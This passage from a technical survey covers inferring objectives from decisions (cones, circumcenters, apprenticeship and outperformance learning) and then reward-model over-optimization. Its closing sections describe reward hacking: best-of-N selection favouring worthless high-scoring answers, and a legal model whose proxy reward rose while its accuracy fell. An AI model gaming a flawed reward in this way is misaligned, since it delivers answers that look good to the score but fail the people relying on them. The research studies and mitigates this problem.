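With 99 validation decisions and γ = 90 per cent, the width is the 90th smallest angle. If the next decision comes from the same distribution, its angle is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the chance that the cone contains weights that explain it is at least 90 per cent. This guarantee holds no matter how poor the estimate in step 2 was, but a poor estimate needs a wider cone.

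The guarantee on decisions uses two measures. The perceived gap is the recommendation's extra cost over the best plan by the person's own impression of the weights, and the actual gap is the same quantity by the true weights. If the cone always contains weights that explain the next decision, then on average

perceived gap ≤ (D + η)μ + ημ_C,

actual gap ≤ (D + η + σ)μ* + (η + σ)μ_C.

D measures the cone's width, and η is the largest distance between two weight vectors that explain the same decision. The three μ terms measure how strongly costs respond to the weights for the person's own decision (μ), the truly best decision (μ*) and the recommended decision (μ_C).

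The first bound comes from comparing the recommendation with the person's decision under weights in the cone that explain that decision. The recommendation has the lowest worst-case cost, so under these weights it costs at most Dμ more than the person's decision. Replacing these weights with the person's actual ones can change the cost of each decision by at most η times its sensitivity, which adds ημ and ημ_C.

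The extra term in the second bound, σ, is the distance between the average perceived weights and the true ones. The observer can't estimate it from decisions. If every manager has heard the same false rumour about lorry prices, σ is large, but their decisions look the same as if the rumour were true. The method therefore protects against scattered misperceptions but not shared ones, which someone has to rule out by other means.

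Lin and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated people who multiplied each true cost by a random factor between 1/2 and 2 and then added noise. The robust decisions reduced the actual gap, compared with acting on a single estimate, by 20 to 30 per cent in a shortest-path problem and by 40 to 57 per cent in a knapsack problem, where people choose items to fit a budget. The perceived gap fell by 15 to 23 per cent in the shortest-path problem and by 14 to 20 per cent in the knapsack problem. The method had no advantage when there were only 160 decisions to divide between training and validation.

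Most of the improvement came by γ = 50 per cent, and higher values made little difference or did slightly worse. The theorem requires coverage of 100 per cent, so it can't fully explain these gains. The simulated errors largely averaged out across people, so the tests don't cover mistakes that people share.

### How much a wrong direction can cost

In *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021) calculate the most an observer can lose in any new problem by acting on the wrong weights. They scale the weights to length 1 and limit the problems so that no decision can lose more than 1. If the angle between the chosen and true weights is φ, the worst possible loss is sin φ when φ is below 90 degrees, and 1 otherwise.

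A choice between two options whose features differ by a vector of length 1 shows why. If this vector is perpendicular to the chosen weights, the observer is indifferent and may take either option. The true weights can then favour the option not taken by as much as sin φ.

An observer who knows only a set of possible weights should therefore choose the circumcenter, the direction that minimizes the largest angle to any weight in the set. For the farmer's first year, the possible weights span 45 degrees, so the circumcenter is within 22.5 degrees of the truth and the loss is at most 0.38. Adding the second year narrows the span to 26.6 degrees and reduces the maximum loss to 0.23. An observer who picked an edge of this narrower set could lose up to 0.45. Besbes and colleagues prove that for some sets with a given largest angle, no method can guarantee a smaller loss than the circumcenter does.

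Unlike most results in either field, this guarantee applies to arbitrary new problems, but it requires a single expert who always chooses optimally for the true weights. It fails badly for the managers. Only one direction explains both the lorry plan and the van plan, so the set has no width and the guaranteed loss is zero. But the true weights are 44.4 degrees from that direction. Multiplying the distance of 100 between the two plans by sin 44.4°, or 0.70, gives 70, which is the excess cost of sending 100 vans.

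Choosing the circumcenter again in every round can also make total regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even with a perfect expert. Besbes and colleagues construct a case where the circumcenter lies on the boundary of the set of possible weights. The learner then faces two options that are nearly tied under the circumcenter but not under the true weights. It picks the wrong one, and the expert's choice rules out only a small part of the set, so the same thing can happen in the next round.

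They enclose the set in a slightly larger cone with an elliptical cross-section, whose centre is always well inside it. A mistake that causes large regret then lets them remove a substantial part of the cone. If the initial set fits in a cone with a half-angle α below 90 degrees, regret over T rounds is at most of order d² ln(T tan α), where d is the number of weights.

### Doing as well as the demonstrator

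Apprenticeship learning avoids choosing one objective by looking for a policy that does well compared with the expert under every cost in some class C. In the form that Junca and Leiva give, the learner solves

β = min over policies π of max over costs c in C of [cost of π under c − cost of the expert under c].

If the true cost belongs to C, the resulting policy costs at most β more than the expert's. The learner could always copy the expert, which would make the difference between their costs zero for every cost in C, so β is at most zero. The learner therefore does at least as well as the expert without knowing the true cost. If the expert is suboptimal under every cost in C, the learner can do better.

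The guarantee covers only objectives in the class. Suppose the driver's usual route takes 30 minutes over 25 km and avoids the dreaded junction. A learner finds a route through the junction that takes 30 minutes over 24 km, which is at least as good for every w in the formula minutes + w × kilometres. But if the driver has w = 1.5 and would accept 8 extra minutes to avoid the junction, the new route is worse, with a total of 74 against 67.5 for the usual one.

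The guarantee also applies only to the environment where the expert acted, because the learner compares its own occupancy measure with the expert's. If half the roads close, the expert's occupancy measure on the new map is unknown. The learner can still plan with a cost in C, but the plan is not guaranteed to match what the expert would have achieved.

### Doing better on every measure

Outperformance inverse optimization, which looks for weights whose optimal decision beats the observed one in every component, sets a stricter benchmark. With all components oriented so that more is better, Kitaoka defines the loss for an observed decision x̂ as

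(highest θᵀx over all feasible x) − (highest θᵀx over feasible x with x ≥ x̂).

The outperformance loss is zero exactly when some decision that is optimal under θ is at least as large as x̂ in every component. Suppose the farmer plants 1 hectare of wheat and 1 of beans in the first year, which is optimal only under θ = 0. The plan (2, 1) has at least as much of each crop and is optimal for every θ₁ from 1/3 to 3/4, so the loss is zero over that range. At θ₁ = 0.3, the best plan is all beans, worth 1.4, while the best plan with at least 1 hectare of each crop is worth 1.35, so the loss is 0.05.

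We may learn nothing about a person from weights with zero loss. When someone chooses 3 projects out of 10, equal weights make every set of 3 equally good, so the loss is zero whichever 3 the person chooses. Kitaoka proves that equal weights have zero loss for a class of problems that includes this one.

Suitable weights may also not exist. Suppose a driver can choose between 20 minutes over 30 km, 30 minutes over 20 km and 26 minutes over 26 km, and takes the last. Neither of the other routes is better on both measures, so only the driver's own route could be an outperforming one. But no weight w makes that route minimize time plus w times distance, because w would have to be at least 1.5 for the route to match the first and at most 0.67 for it to match the second.

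When an observer does find weights that succeed on all N observed decisions, with no ties, the probability that they fail in a new situation is at most

(2/N) × [d log₂(2eNκ²/d) + log₂(2/q)]

with probability at least 1 − q. Here κ is the largest number of different solutions that the solver could return in any one situation. With 20 weights, κ = 100 and q = 0.05, the bound is 10 per cent for 10,000 decisions and 1.1 per cent for 100,000. The rate is the best possible up to logarithmic factors when κ is fixed, but in problems with whole-number decisions κ can grow exponentially with d, which adds a term of order d²/N. The bound doesn't require the person to be optimal, a major advantage over the bound of Fatemi and colleagues for noiseless data.

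In knapsack experiments, Kitaoka took optimal decisions and lowered each component by 1 with probability 0.2. The table shows how often the fitted weights outperformed all 20 observed decisions. Kitaoka used the same optimization method for both losses.

| Number of weights | Outperformance loss | Suboptimality loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 16% |
| 60 | 92% | 0% |
| 100 | 76% | 0% |

The outperformance loss did better in 14 of 15 comparisons across five kinds of problem and three optimization methods. One test used real choices, treating the papers researchers cited as a reading list meant to cover as many words as possible. The success rates in the table are for the observed situations, so they show that the method can find such weights but not how well the weights work in new situations.

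Like apprenticeship learning, outperformance fails if the list of measures leaves something out. For example, the driver's new route through the junction outperforms the old one on time and distance, even if it is worse on something the list omits.

### When the learner cannot copy the expert

A learner can't always fall back on copying the expert, because it may be unable to do what the expert does. A robot may have fewer joints than the person who demonstrates a task, and a self-driving car may not detect everything a human driver sees. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies learners whose possible policies don't include the expert's.

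Without further assumptions, no algorithm can solve this problem efficiently. In some tasks with two actions and H steps, a learner needs on the order of 2ᴴ queries (about a billion for 30 steps), even if it can ask how good any action would be under the expert's policy.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore introduce a condition on how flexible the learner is. In the states the expert visits, they compare the improvement from taking the best possible action with the improvement that the learner's own range of policies allows. The largest average difference, over all current policies and all rewards in the assumed class, is ε_Π. With unlimited demonstrations and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, their algorithm's loss compared with the expert is at most of order

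Hε_Π + H²ε + H√(ln|R| / n),

where ε is the error in optimizing the policy, |R| is the number of rewards in the class and n is the number of training rounds. More computation reduces the last two terms, but the first is fixed. If H is 100 and ε_Π is 0.05, the first term is 5 out of a possible total of 100. If ε_Π is 1, it is 100 and the bound guarantees nothing.

Efficient methods often reduce exploration by starting the learner's practice runs from states that the expert visited. This can backfire if the learner can't follow the expert's route. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze where a block kept it from taking the expert's route. Of the methods that involved practice in the maze, only the one that started runs from states on a different, passable route solved it. These states came from a separate set of runs, which the learner used only for practice and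 did not try to imitate.

The theory also assumes that the class R contains the true reward. A learner that can't copy the expert has to decide which differences from the expert's behavior matter, and it ignores any that don't affect the rewards in R.

### When conditions change

An inferred objective is most useful when conditions have changed and past decisions no longer show what to do. Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, ask when an organization should replace a decision that was optimal under old conditions. Their method, RADAR, infers weights from the original decision, then estimates how far that decision falls short of the best one under current conditions.

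Many different weights may be consistent with the original decision, so the shortfall is known only as a range. The organization can keep the decision if the whole range is below its tolerance, and should replace it if the whole range is above. If the tolerance falls within the range, there isn't enough evidence to tell whether to keep or replace the decision.

Suppose the farmer has planted (2, 1) under the first year's limits, so that θ₁ is between 1/3 and 3/4, and a new seed then doubles the yield of beans. The old plan is still the best if θ₁ is at least 1/2, but at θ₁ = 1/3, planting only beans would be worth 0.67 more. With a tolerance of 0.1, an adviser therefore can't tell whether the farmer should change plans. The planting from the year when land was the only limit would settle this, since it showed that θ₁ is at least 1/2. The adviser would then know that the old plan is still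 optimal, without knowing θ₁ exactly. Measuring the new yields more accurately wouldn't help, because the uncertainty is about the farmer's values.

If both yields had doubled, the old plan would still be optimal for every θ₁ in the range, but a test for changed conditions would raise an alarm anyway. Zheng and colleagues compared RADAR with a general test for changes in the data, in experiments where they allocated storage capacity among three groups of products. After a large change that didn't affect the best allocation, RADAR raised a false alarm in 6 per cent of runs and the general test in all of them. After a harmful change, RADAR detected it in 68 per cent of runs and the general test in 66 per cent.

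They also applied the method to Atlanta's police zones, which stayed in place from December 2011 to March 2019. They assumed planners wanted to balance a weighted sum of response time and workload across zones, and inferred the weight from the plan itself. RADAR first raised an alarm in June 2016, while the general test did so at every check from the start. The plan that replaced the zones in 2019 reduced workload imbalance by 43 per cent. This supports the alarm, but it doesn't show that the inferred weight was right or that June 2016 was the right moment. The guarantees assume that the form of the objective is correct and that the original plan was optimal for it.

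A learner can also adopt the wrong goal when the reward is right but the training situations rarely distinguish that goal from the true one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two training objectives for this problem. If only 1 situation in 100 distinguishes the goals, and pursuing the wrong one there loses 1 unit of reward, a policy with the wrong goal loses just 0.01 on average, so training that maximizes average reward may still produce such a policy. The paper proves that nearly minimizing the worst-case expected regret rules out such policies. To apply this result, developers must measure regret against the true goal during training, which they can't do when the recovered reward is itself wrong.

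### Low average error and strong optimization

Optimization changes the situation even when the prompts stay the same, because it shifts attention to answers with high scores. Under the usual penalty for moving away from the original model π₀, the ideal trained model is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r̂(y)/λ),

where r̂ is the reward model's score. With λ = 1, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about 148 if its score is 5 higher. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the consequence as a reweighting. The errors that matter are those on high-scoring answers, so a low average error on the original model's answers isn't enough.

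Best-of-N selection makes the effect easy to calculate. A developer samples N answers and returns the one with the highest score. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write Q(u) for the average true quality of answers at quantile u of the scores, so that u = 0.99 means a score higher than 99 per cent of answers. The expected quality of the selected answer is

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N uᴺ⁻¹ du.

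Suppose that true quality equals u for the bottom 99 per cent of scores, but the top 1 per cent are worthless answers that score highly only because of a flaw in the reward model. This reward model ranks about 98 per cent of random pairs correctly. But if we select the highest-scoring of N = 64 answers, about 47 per cent of the selected answers come from the worthless top 1 per cent.

| Answers sampled (N) | Average true quality of the selected answer |
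|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 0.51 |
| 256 | 0.08 |

A developer who tested the reward model on random pairs, or tried best-of-10, would see excellent results. But with best-of-64 almost all the benefit is gone, and with best-of-256 the selected answers are far worse than random ones. Low average error therefore doesn't guarantee low regret.

An imperfect reward model needn't cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that equals the true reward plus a constant, which is wrong everywhere but selects the best answer every time. Gui and colleagues prove that V(N) can turn down only if Q does. They also analyse scores that equal a bounded true reward plus independent noise:

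| Noise in the score | Effect of sampling more answers |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | Quality keeps rising towards the maximum |
| Laplace, with fatter tails | Quality levels off below the maximum |
| Heavy-tailed, such as Student's t | Quality eventually returns to that of a random answer |

When the errors in a score are heavy-tailed, an extreme score is more likely to reflect an extreme error than a good answer. Even with Gaussian errors, picking the highest-scoring answer can be worse than picking at random if the errors are larger for bad answers than for good ones.

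*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under general conditions, as optimization increases with best-of-N and similar methods, true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction once. When it rises and then falls, the paper calls the peak the hacking threshold.

### How often over-optimization happens

Gui and colleagues tested learned reward models on answers that a program can check and found few declines in correctness. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt, failures at the top of the scores were rare and occurred only in code generation. In a separate test with 256 answers per mathematics problem, correctness declined when one reward model received only the answer, without the question. It peaked at N = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at N = 256. When the reward model also received the question,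 they found no clear decline. These results are reassuring about moderate selection, but 32 or 256 samples can't reveal a flaw that affects one answer in 10,000.

Training can search much further than selection. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal reasoning model whose proxy reward rose during reinforcement learning while its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. The trained model got 141 examples wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 changed in the other direction. Its answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. Accuracy on a smaller test set had already fallen to 33 per cent within the first 45 of 476 training steps.

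Developers usually try to prevent this by limiting the KL divergence K between the trained model and the original one. In 2023, Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and found that the gold reward first rises in proportion to √K, then levels off or falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data. In their model, true rewards follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation s, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons, no method can raise the average true reward by more than

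s√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and contain no information about any others. The best of n Gaussian draws is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, which sets the data limit. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), moving further from the original model can't raise the data limit, but it can still exploit errors in the reward model. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by a factor of only about 1.4.

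Aouad and colleagues tested this law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, which they trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this peak, log M explained 99.0 per cent and √M explained 80.3 per cent, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. The experiment also treats the gold model as the truth, so it leaves out any further loss that arises when human votes misrepresent what people want, as they do for the population with a strong minority.

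Retraining the reward model on the kind of answers the trained model now produces addresses the cause more directly. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reuses the original comparisons but gives more weight to answers the current model is likely to produce. This reweighting improved results in summarization and chatbot tasks, but it can't add information about answers nobody compared. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that collecting new human feedback and retraining slows over-optimization, but each round gains less than the one before.

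Gui and colleagues instead propose limiting N. They use half of a set of checked answers to look for a drop in quality among the highest-scoring ones and choose a limit, then test the limit on the other half. Their measure predicts where a limit will help about as well as ordinary ranking accuracy does. Developers can use this method only where someone can check the true quality of answers, as with mathematics and code, but they often train reward models because no such check exists.
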